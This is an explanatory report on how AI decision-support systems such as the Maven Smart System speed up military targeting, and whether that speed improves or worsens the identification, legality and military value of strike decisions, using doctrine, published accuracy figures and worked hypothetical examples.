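# AI-enabled targeting speed and the quality of military decisions

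## Targeting, decision-support systems and what counts as a good decision

Military targeting is choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or some other means, to each target. Armed forces have used artificial intelligence for this since the late 2010s. Software sorts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, marks possible targets on a map and proposes ways to strike them. Staffs that once needed hours or days for this work can now do parts of it in minutes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the United States, Israel and Ukraine among the adopters and notes Chinese experiments.

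Supporters of AI decision-support systems say the time saved lets people check, wait and think. Critics say militaries use it to strike more targets, with less scrutiny of each. Testing either claim requires knowing how time is spent in a strike and what would make one decision better than another.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a drone camera picks up a truck with what looks like a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides what happens next into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain or the targeting cycle.

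In the find step, an analyst watching the video decides that the truck deserves a closer look. Commanders have already limited this choice by setting priorities for what analysts should look for. The truck is now a nomination, which is a possible target that a person or software has put forward for others to examine.

Fixing the truck means establishing what and exactly where it is. Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, point more sensors at it, which may mean taking a surveillance aircraft off another job. They can often decide that themselves, but sometimes the air component commander, the general in charge of air operations, has to. They also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, which limits the time available for the later steps. Meanwhile, in the track step, sensors keep following the truck. If it drives under a bridge and two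 similar trucks come out, the staff have to fix it again.

Most of the checking happens in the target step, which can take the longest. Staff compare the truck and its surroundings with the rules of engagement (standing orders on when force is allowed) and with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm it would do to nearby people and buildings. Authority to approve the strike starts with the joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation. For urgent targets, it can pass down through the air component commander to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its current-operations team. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American military's joint targeting manual, a strike whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold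 goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president for approval. The manual also rules out basing the decision on a casualty estimate alone.

In the engage step, the staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to an aircrew, who release the weapon. In the assess step, analysts use new sensor data from the site to judge whether the strike did what the commander wanted and whether to recommend another.

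The officer who approves the strike therefore makes only part of the decision. Other people have already determined what the truck is, where it is and how close the nearest houses are. If they made a mistake at the fix step, the officer may not catch it, even with a careful review.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The truck turned up during operations, so striking it is dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about early enough to schedule. The commander first states aims and priorities. Staff study how the enemy's forces and supplies fit together and pick targets whose loss would matter, and a board checks each one against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. The commander approves a ranked list, units fly the missions, and analysts assess the results.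 The crew normally has final authority to release a weapon in these planned strikes, since the commander has approved the mission in advance.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing. The Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. The same general standards of evidence apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Air Force doctrine is more explicit that deciding faster raises risk, because people have less time to coordinate. The risks it lists include harm to non-combatants and fire on friendly troops, and commanders have to weigh these against the risk of letting the target get away.

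Deliberate targeting has the opposite problem. In the American air version, about 72 hours pass between the commander's guidance and the start of the day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace this timetable to the Vietnam War, and one of them saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When dozens of known targets suddenly became urgent, the planning cycle could not accommodate them and the few aircraft on call could not strike them all. Units do not always follow the plan anyway. Odom, a retired American brigadier general, writes in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that in exercise after exercise, army divisions drop their deliberate plan on the day and hit what they find.

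The value of a saved hour depends on the target. A bunker that has stood in the same place for ten years will still be there tomorrow, and staff who finish its file early can keep studying the site. For the truck, an hour saved on paperwork may be the only hour anyone has to watch who gets in and out.

### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather and analyse data and to propose options to people who decide. It does not itself release a weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clean definition in the literature, so they define such a system by six functions, all of which it performs:

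- **Ingest:** it takes in data of many kinds, from radar tracks to social-media posts, and keeps a common store of knowledge up to date.
- **Generate:** it draws from that store what a particular user needs. An artillery officer might get a list of likely threats, an order of priority and the units best placed to fire.
- **Enable:** it lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate:** it carries out routine steps after a decision, such as sending target data and fire orders to a gun battery once a person has approved them.
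- **Share:** it gives other authorised users the same picture, filtered by what each may see.
- **Interface:** it connects directly to existing command and weapons systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Much of this list involves fetching, copying and passing on information. A system can save a lot of time on these tasks without anyone thinking faster about whether to strike.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that decision-support systems do not "make" decisions but often influence them heavily. For example, a list that ranks twenty possible targets by priority has already steered the person who reads it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which is disputed.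 They also note that armed forces used computerised aids for decades before the present wave of AI. Those older aids follow fixed rules, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems find patterns in large bodies of data, and users often cannot reconstruct how they reached a result.

The best-known example began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, make the first pass through drone footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had recorded more video than trained analysts could view, and some of it was never reviewed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the project grew into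 the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main AI decision-support system for targeting. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The system draws a yellow box around a detected object. On one screen, a user can select the object, compare the available means of striking it by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, has said that before such tools staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is his recollection, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, such tools could save a lot of time without touching the analysis.

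Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that such a weapon need not contain any AI; some people count landmines. Its users decide beforehand what kinds of target it may attack, but the weapon selects the specific target, whereas a person does so when using a decision-support system. Decision-support software may help at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage.

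The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters most when the machine is wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person has the time and inclination to question the output. The same system can also work either way depending on its setting. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own.

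### Boyd's loop and three kinds of speed

The military case for speed predates AI targeting software. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who, from the 1970s, described combat as a contest between two sides that each repeat the same loop. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean, given its training and expectations), decides, acts, and then observes again. In his account, the side that completes the loop faster changes the situation while its opponent is still responding to the previous one, so after a few rounds the opponent's actions no longer fit the facts.

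People who cite Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop as a reason for haste tend to skip the orient stage, which Boyd treated as central. A headquarters that has misread the situation gains nothing by acting on that misreading sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the hope behind military AI as a presumption that it will both accelerate and improve the loop. These are separate claims that need separate evidence.

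"Speed" here means three things. The first is the time a single decision takes, from nomination to approval or rejection. Review time is the part of this that a person spends checking. The second is throughput, the number of targets decided on in a given time. The third is tempo, the pace of operations as a whole relative to the enemy's.

Throughput, time per decision and tempo can change independently. A headquarters that doubles its staff can double its throughput while each decision takes as long as before. Software may cut the time needed for one urgent target without increasing the number of targets struck per day, because no more aircraft are available. A force can strike twice as many targets without gaining any tempo if the extra strikes do not disrupt anything the enemy is trying to do. Boyd's argument is about tempo, so it supports more strikes only where they keep the enemy off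 balance, and shorter reviews only where the minutes saved matter.

### What makes a decision good

Decision quality means how well a decision identifies the target, respects the law of war and serves the military aim, given what could be known at the time.

Identification comes first because the rest depends on it. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the bombs hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office.

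The legality of an attack depends on three principles. Under distinction, attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under precautions, the attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This last principle bears most directly on review time.

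Of the measures of a good decision, military effect is the easiest to neglect in the pursuit of speed. Under American doctrine, a target matters only if hitting it helps to achieve an objective, so a strike on a correctly identified, lawful target can still be wasted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against "simply servicing a list of targets", and the U.S. Air Force describes how staff caught up in the daily routine can fall into this.

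The error rate per decision is different from the total number of errors. If a staff makes *N* decisions and a share *p* of them is wrong, it makes *N* × *p* errors. In a hypothetical case, a staff that makes 40 decisions a day at an error rate of 5 percent makes two errors a day. If better software lowers the rate to 4 percent but the staff doubles its output to 80 decisions a day, daily errors rise to 3.2. The rate would have to fall to 2.5 percent to keep them at two. An air force could therefore truthfully report that its accuracy had improved even though people living under the strikes were seeing more mistakes.

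Damage assessment records what happened to the target, which is a poor guide to how well anyone decided on a single strike. An officer who approves a strike after a glance at the screen may happen to hit an arms depot. Another may watch a house for hours, see no sign of civilians, and learn after the strike that a family was sheltering in the cellar. Results over many strikes do give some evidence about the decision process, provided that the records for each process are kept separate. Odom found that the divisions in his exercises tracked damage from deliberate and dynamic strikes together, so they could not tell which process had produced the result.

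If ten people each work eight hours a day on nominations, and each nomination takes one person two hours (ninety minutes to gather the material and thirty to review it), the team decides 40 a day. If software then cuts the gathering by an hour, the team can still decide 40 a day and review each for ninety minutes instead of thirty, or it can keep the thirty-minute review and decide 80. The software saves an hour per nomination in both cases, so the time saved doesn't show whether that hour went into the same decision or into another one.

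## Which steps of targeting AI shortens, and by how much

The Maven Smart System saves time mostly by gathering information and passing it on faster. American officers have given figures for these steps, such as how long a target's details take to reach a missile crew. They have said much less publicly about how long people spend checking a target, or how often those people get it wrong.

### A nomination's path through the software

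Suppose the truck with the tarpaulin appears again, and this time the staff uses the Maven Smart System. Information about the truck enters the system through data feeds. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 feeds in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The feeds often come in incompatible formats, and the software puts them all on one map. Before that, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that getting from a detection to a strike used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. People still decide where to point the sensors and which feeds to include.

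Computer-vision models then search images from the feeds for vehicles, ships, aircraft and other equipment, and put a labelled yellow box around the truck. The map outlines friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue. This step could save a great deal of time because there are so many images to review. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

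A person still has to confirm what the software identifies. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. The software picked a decommissioned tank out of satellite images, but messaged a rocket launcher only after soldiers had agreed that the object was a tank.

People also have to monitor the detector itself. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says that early versions in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so the detection boxes flickered on and off and analysts stopped using them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), she says that when American staff began helping Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and engineers had to retrain them, sometimes overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco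 2024) reports that soldiers in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did the most to turn Maven into a targeting tool, switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy dropping.

Once an analyst has confirmed the truck, the software helps build its target file by gathering the location, the images and any related reports. It also adds the truck to a ranked list that is the same for every authorised user. In air headquarters, staff have mostly kept such lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies stop matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that these mismatches can kill people, because one headquarters may move a building from the target list to the no-strike list while another is still planning from the old copy. A shared list prevents that mistake as well as saving time. Someone still has to judge whether the truck is a lawful target and whether destroying it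 would achieve anything.

The next step is to match the truck with a weapon. The software ranks the ways of striking it based on the truck's position and the state of nearby units, and a person picks one. Working out which unit can reach the truck soonest is easier than working out which weapon would destroy it and spare the house behind it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably make the second judgment, and they would leave it to experienced planners.

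The request for approval and the file then go up the chain of command electronically. When an officer approves the request, the software sends the target data and the order to the unit that will fire. The most dramatic speedup is in this handover. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports an August 2024 talk by Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander. He said that in a first experiment in 2020, it took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass an inflatable tank's details digitally to a Marine missile system. By 2024 the same handover took under a minute. Cogbill's figures do not show how much of the 743 minutes was spent checking the target and how much was spent getting the two services' computers to exchange data. A handover of under a minute can't include much checking, so any careful review has to come before it.

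After the strike, analysts still judge the damage from the sensor feeds, and the system stores their assessment with the rest of the file.

Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, divides the work similarly in an article for the Modern War Institute. He would have software recognize patterns, pair weapons with targets and time strikes, while people check rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity. He also rules out some kinds of algorithm, however fast, because their choice of target cannot be explained and a commander is legally answerable for it.

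### What language models added

The Maven Smart System has used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for the paperwork and analysis around a target. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model from Anthropic, to classified networks. According to CSIS, the resulting tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants that draw on the organisation's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and suggest what the enemy intends. Manson told Bateman that the models do not find the targets in the images but speed up the steps that lead to a decision.

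According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. In her book, an unnamed official at the geospatial agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Both accounts come through Manson and give the same ratio for language models, so they are probably one estimate. Combined, the tenfold and fivefold increases would mean a fiftyfold rise, from about 100 targets a day to 5,000.

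"Process" could mean anything from listing a detection to approving a strike, and neither account explains how processing was measured. The figure of 5,000 targets a day is a measure of throughput, not of review time or strikes. Handling that many one at a time around the clock would leave about 17 seconds for each, but many people work on them at once. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and the number of aircraft and missiles would limit that total however fast the software ran.

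Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. In the same message he said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, so the time savings may apply only to the work before that decision. But faster preparation can also change how people decide. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the software but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

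### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure for AI targeting is about staff numbers. Probasco reported in 2024 that a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. She writes that many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history.

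The corps managed this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. Its spokesman told Janes in 2021 that the exercises were meant to support targeting decisions in large-scale combat with AI. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The exercises start with simple simulations and build up to live fire at practice targets. Developers rework the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

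Probasco worked under an agreement with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps, which shared data from the system. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. Her paper is about how the corps got the software built. It gives no source for the comparison, no number of targets and no times. The date is also uncertain, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the achievement in 2022, while CSIS ties it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

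The small cell achieved comparable efficiency, but Probasco does not say how many of its targets were wrong, how many real ones it missed or how long anyone spent on each. An exercise could have measured all of this, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets.

The two headcounts may also cover different work. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which could include people who supported it from outside, whereas the figure of 20 covers only the cell itself. Engineers from the software companies worked alongside the soldiers in the exercises, and at least 21 companies had helped build the system.

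The accuracy figures would be useful for another reason. Cukor, Maven's first director, recalled that staff spent 3 percent of their time on analysis. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its analysis took the equivalent of 60 full-time people. A cell of 20 would have only a third of that capacity, even if it gathered no information and spent all its time on analysis. Either the software took over some of the analysis, people did less of it, the 3 percent figure is too high, or the headcounts aren't comparable. Public sources don't show which explanation is correct.

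According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to go much further, with firing units making a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. One person making these decisions one at a time would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people dividing them up would have 72 seconds per decision. Giving every decision a thirty-minute review at that pace would take 500 people.

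At this rate, a full day would bring 24,000 decisions, nearly five times the capacity that Manson reports for the system with language models. Some would be easy, such as dismissing a boulder that the software has marked as a tank, so the hard ones could get more than 72 seconds each. But the Army's goal sets no numerical standard for the quality of the decisions.

### How accurate the detection is

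Detection is the one step with public accuracy figures. The most useful set comes from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's AI targeting work and spoke at an online event run by Defense One and Nextgov on 28 October 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his figures from a recent test:

| Who looked | Precision |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 44% |
| People alone | about 85% |
| People told by the software where to look | over 95% |

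With the software's help, an analyst could search 700 square kilometres of imagery in about one hour, down from more than 320 minutes, by checking only the places the software had marked. The software's precision, which normally means the share of marked objects that are correctly identified, was 44 percent. At that rate, 56 of every 100 marks are wrong, so analysts are still needed to reject them.

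This is the strongest public evidence that AI can make detection both faster and more accurate. But it comes from the officer in charge of the programme, and the report does not give the number of images, the kind of target or the terrain. Precision also doesn't measure what the software misses, such as a rocket launcher in a spot the analyst may then never look at.

O'Callaghan said the gain allowed the corps "not only to conduct more targeting, but to conduct it quicker", and with more targeting, the number of errors can rise even if the error rate falls. Suppose that analysts without the software mark 100 objects in 320 minutes, and 15 are wrong. With it, they could mark about 530 in the same time. At 95 percent precision, about 27 would be wrong, which is nearly twice as many errors even though the error rate is two-thirds lower. If they marked only 100, five would be wrong and they would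 have more than four hours left.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the corps. The figures come from Manson's "AI Warfare Is Already Here", which Bloomberg Businessweek published on 28 February 2024.

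The rise from 44 to 60 percent may not reflect two years of progress, though engineers did retrain the algorithms in between, for Ukraine among other places. O'Callaghan's figure is for precision, the share of the software's identifications that were correct, but "correctly identified about 60 percent of the time" could also describe the share of real objects that the software recognised. A detector can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other. The kinds of object and the landscape may have differed too. The same article says that Maven's training images came mostly from deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere. The two reports give similar figures for people working alone, about 85 and 84 percent. Only O'Callaghan's test measured people and software working together, which is how the corps uses the system.

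Fudzilla (2021) quotes an official named Simpson on a military algorithm that was right 25 percent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. A busy staff might try to save time by reviewing only the detections that the software is unsure about, but with this algorithm they would have accepted most of its mistakes.

Newer figures measure the speed and quality of planning. Breaking Defense (2026) reports an Air Force experiment in which software and people drew up plans for set problems, such as organising an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Colonel John Ohlund said the software produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 percent of the best system's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. At least one algorithm also made fewer errors than the human planners.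 These results are encouraging for planning, but the experiment did not test target identification, such as judging whether a truck is a rocket launcher, because the planners received problems that were already defined.

CSIS says that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon comparison, but gives no accuracy figure. The only recent evidence on detection comes from Manson, who says that developers moved Maven's algorithms onto drones and fed them a huge amount of data on Chinese ships, after which the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. This is weak evidence about the main system, because recognising a ship from a small moving drone is probably harder than finding one in a satellite image. Any estimate of Maven's detection accuracy in 2026 therefore has to rely on figures from 2021 and 2024.

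### What could shrink in the 72-hour air tasking cycle

Scarlet Dragon concerned army artillery. Planned air strikes are more complicated, because each one needs an aircraft, a crew, fuel from a tanker and often escorts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through the American 72-hour planning cycle stage by stage to see where software could help. Nobody has built the system they propose, so its time savings are estimates.

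| Stage | Hours before missions start | What software could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Not estimated | Set the aims and priorities |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list and file for all headquarters; a significant speed-up, but no figure | Judge, nominate and rank targets |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, shared with allocation | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available | Choose the weapon and plan the attack |
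| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, shared with choosing weapons | Produce a schedule in minutes | Review and revise it over a few hours |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Generate them almost at the push of a button | Check and approve them |

Allocation is the step where AI would most clearly save time. Planners have to fit hundreds of missions to a limited number of aircraft, and each change forces others. If a new target appears, they pull an aircraft off another mission, and its replacement needs a different tanker. Parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS already solve similar scheduling problems by computer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that, with comparable tools, allocation would take perhaps a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18, and that nearly all of that time would be spent on review. The target list currently closes 36 hours before the missions start, largely because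 late additions are hard to fit in. Faster scheduling would let commanders add targets later, or study doubtful ones for longer before committing to them.

Writing the orders is even more mechanical. Staff assign call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times to every aircraft, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. Choosing weapons is less mechanical because planners still have to decide how to attack the target, though software can save them from calling each squadron to ask what it has available.

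It is harder to estimate how much time AI would save in choosing targets. Software could eliminate the copying between spreadsheets that takes up part of the 24 hours set aside for this step, but not the arguments over whether a target is worth hitting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a speed-up like the one in Scarlet Dragon, but they do not separate the clerical hours from the hours of judgement, which is the breakdown most needed to estimate the saving.

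Software could speed up the stages of the 72-hour cycle that run from 60 to 12 hours before the missions. Even if those stages took no time, the cycle would still last 24 hours, with 12 for guidance and 12 between the orders and the first mission. If, more modestly, allocation fell from 18 hours to three and the orders from six to one, the cycle would last about 52 hours.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think access to information would be a bigger obstacle than the software. Much of the information the software would need is in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units, and until those units share it, someone will have to keep phoning them for it.

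## How speed could make targeting decisions better

People who expect speed to improve decisions hope commanders will use the hours saved to choose targets later and study them longer, not only to plan more missions.

### Fresher information and moving targets

Information about a target goes out of date. Staff may estimate how many civilians are near a building from images taken at one moment, and the strike may follow days or weeks later. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) identifies this as a serious weakness of such estimates. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. Sometimes people moved into the area after the staff had finished the estimate, and militaries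 have no standard way of checking for such changes before they strike. If the staff finish their other work in an hour instead of a day, there is less time for anything to change, which benefits nearby civilians as well as the attacker. But in other cases the civilians were already hiding in the building when the staff made the estimate, and a faster strike would not have saved them.

An attacker also benefits from reaching a target before it moves. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, argues this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* He says American forces once passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that getting approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

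Deptula himself, though, attributes these delays to rules. Early in the Afghan war, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and in Syria some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Sending a general the file within a minute does not make the general decide sooner. Software could help only if it found enough evidence about civilians to satisfy a rule like Syria's sooner.

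### Freed staff and automatic checks

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision-support systems to make planning faster and more flexible, with fewer staff, while keeping quality and human judgement at their present level. This is a more modest claim than that decisions would improve. Having fewer staff also conflicts with the idea of freeing people for judgement, because officers who no longer have to copy coordinates can spend that time questioning targets only if the headquarters keeps them.

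Staff whose time AI frees up would have plenty of work that needs judgement. Lewis and Ilachinski think AI is badly suited to finding another way to achieve a commander's aim, or to moving forces so that they will not need heavy weapons among civilians. They cite a unit in Afghanistan that stopped raiding and instead carried out a census with local forces. The census taught the unit about the area and uncovered fighters hiding there.

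Time saved on early steps could also be used for tactical patience, which means holding fire to observe longer when the situation allows. The term dates from the Afghan campaign in 2009. In one case that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military convoys often used and suspected them of laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they flew round to look from another angle and saw that the two were children.

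Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest several checks that software could run while people are busy with the target:

- It could warn of people entering the area. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings, so crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view first.
- It could compare new images with those behind the casualty estimate and point out differences, such as extra cars beside a building.
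- It could notice that a vehicle is no longer the one the staff started following, as might happen when the truck with the tarpaulin comes out from under a bridge.
- It could recognise a red cross or red crescent, which an operator using an infrared sensor may miss because the colours are hard to distinguish.

Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on recognising protected symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest the other checks as promising places to start. In 2022, they saw no military seeking equipment specifically to protect civilians.

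Palantir has since built a tool that does something close to part of this list. Its engineers showed the tool at a 2025 exhibition in Washington. It searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the tool always searches the no-strike list, and that the user chooses any other data to search, the distance from the target and how often to repeat the search. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent social-media posts and reports from aid groups. A related program marks possible civilians in the sensor data, and a user confirms or rejects each mark.

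A staff checking by hand could hardly search so many sources, let alone repeat the search just before firing. But an empty result means only that no database has an entry nearby, and a family that moved in last week will not be in any of them. The danger is that people will take an empty result to mean that no civilians are there. The article gives no figures for how many civilians the tools find or miss.

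### What 15 saved minutes can buy

Suppose the probability that the truck is still in place *t* minutes after an analyst spots it is exp(−*t*/60), so a little over a third of such trucks would still be there after an hour. Suppose also that the staff identify it correctly with probability 1 − 0.4exp(−*w*/10) after watching it for *w* minutes. They would be right 60 percent of the time without watching, and more often the longer they watched. These numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff between identifying the truck correctly and acting before it leaves.

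Without the software, the staff need 20 minutes for processing and then watch the truck for 10. After those 30 minutes, there is a 61 percent chance that the truck is still there, and the staff have an 85 percent chance of identifying it correctly. The software cuts processing to 5 minutes. The table shows what the staff could do with the 15 minutes saved, assuming for simplicity that they fire at anything that hasn't left.

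| Use of the saved time | Minutes to strike | Still there | Correctly identified | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 30 | 61% | 85% | 52 per 100 nominations | 9 per 100 nominations |
| Strike earlier | 15 | 78% | 85% | 66 per 100 | 11 per 100 |
| Watch for 25 minutes | 30 | 61% | 97% | 59 per 100 | 2 per 100 |
| Take a second target | 15 each | 78% | 85% | 133 per 200 | 23 per 200 |

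Striking earlier raises the number of wrong strikes, even though the staff are just as accurate, because people they misidentify have less time to leave. A farmer whose truck they mistake for a rocket launcher might have driven off within half an hour. Watching for longer prevents most of the wrong strikes. It still produces more correct strikes than the old process, but fewer correct strikes than striking early.

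In this example, faster processing gives the commander no reason to watch the truck for longer. The best watching time depends on how much the commander minds mistakes. A commander who wants as many correct strikes per nomination as possible should watch for about 10 minutes, whether processing takes 20 minutes or 5. If the commander thinks one wrong strike cancels out three correct ones, the best time rises to about 24 minutes, again regardless of processing time. Processing time makes no difference because the truck is equally likely to leave in any given minute, so each minute of watching reduces the remaining chance of a strike by the same proportion.

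If the truck were instead certain to stay for 30 minutes and then leave, the staff could spend all 15 saved minutes watching it without adding to the risk that it leaves before they act. The argument that speed allows patience is strongest when the staff know roughly how long they have.

### The reply from the Red Cross

Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, questioned the argument in a 2023 blog post. They accept that AI could help people make decisions that endanger fewer civilians if it gathers information about them faster and from more places. But they doubt that hurrying through the early steps leaves more time for tactical patience, because people need time to see, understand and develop options throughout the process, not only right before firing.

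The truck example assumed that no one watches the truck during processing, but a drone can keep watching while the staff do their paperwork. In that case, the old process gave them 30 minutes of watching and an accuracy of 98 percent. If they use the software to strike after 15 minutes, accuracy falls to 91 percent. Wrong strikes rise from about one per 100 nominations to seven, because the slow paperwork had unintentionally given the staff more time to watch. If they still wait until the thirtieth minute to strike, they watch for no longer than before, though more of them may be free to look at the screen.

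Stewart and Hinds also point out that nobody can speed up a pattern of life, the observed routine of people in and around a place. Learning who visits a house over three days takes three days. Software can search old footage in seconds, but footage of Kabul from before the Taliban took the city in August 2021 would have been a poor guide to how people behaved afterwards. They are right, but the fixed time needed for observation is also a reason to speed up the paperwork.

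Their point about understanding is harder to answer. A planner who works through conflicting reports learns why one explanation of a building is more convincing than another, while an officer who receives a finished recommendation may know only which explanation was chosen. The loss depends on which work the software takes over. An analyst learns little about a neighbourhood by retyping coordinates, but much more by reconciling two accounts of who lives there. Decision-support systems do both kinds of work, so the total hours saved don't show how much understanding was lost.

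Time also lets commanders bring up a unit with a more suitable weapon or issue a warning, and lets civilians take shelter or leave. A faster review at headquarters helps civilians do this only if the commander puts off the strike.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla parked in a courtyard. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Stewart and Hinds use the strike to show why time matters. They quote General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, who said his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". In the same briefing, he said "this was not a rushed strike" (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

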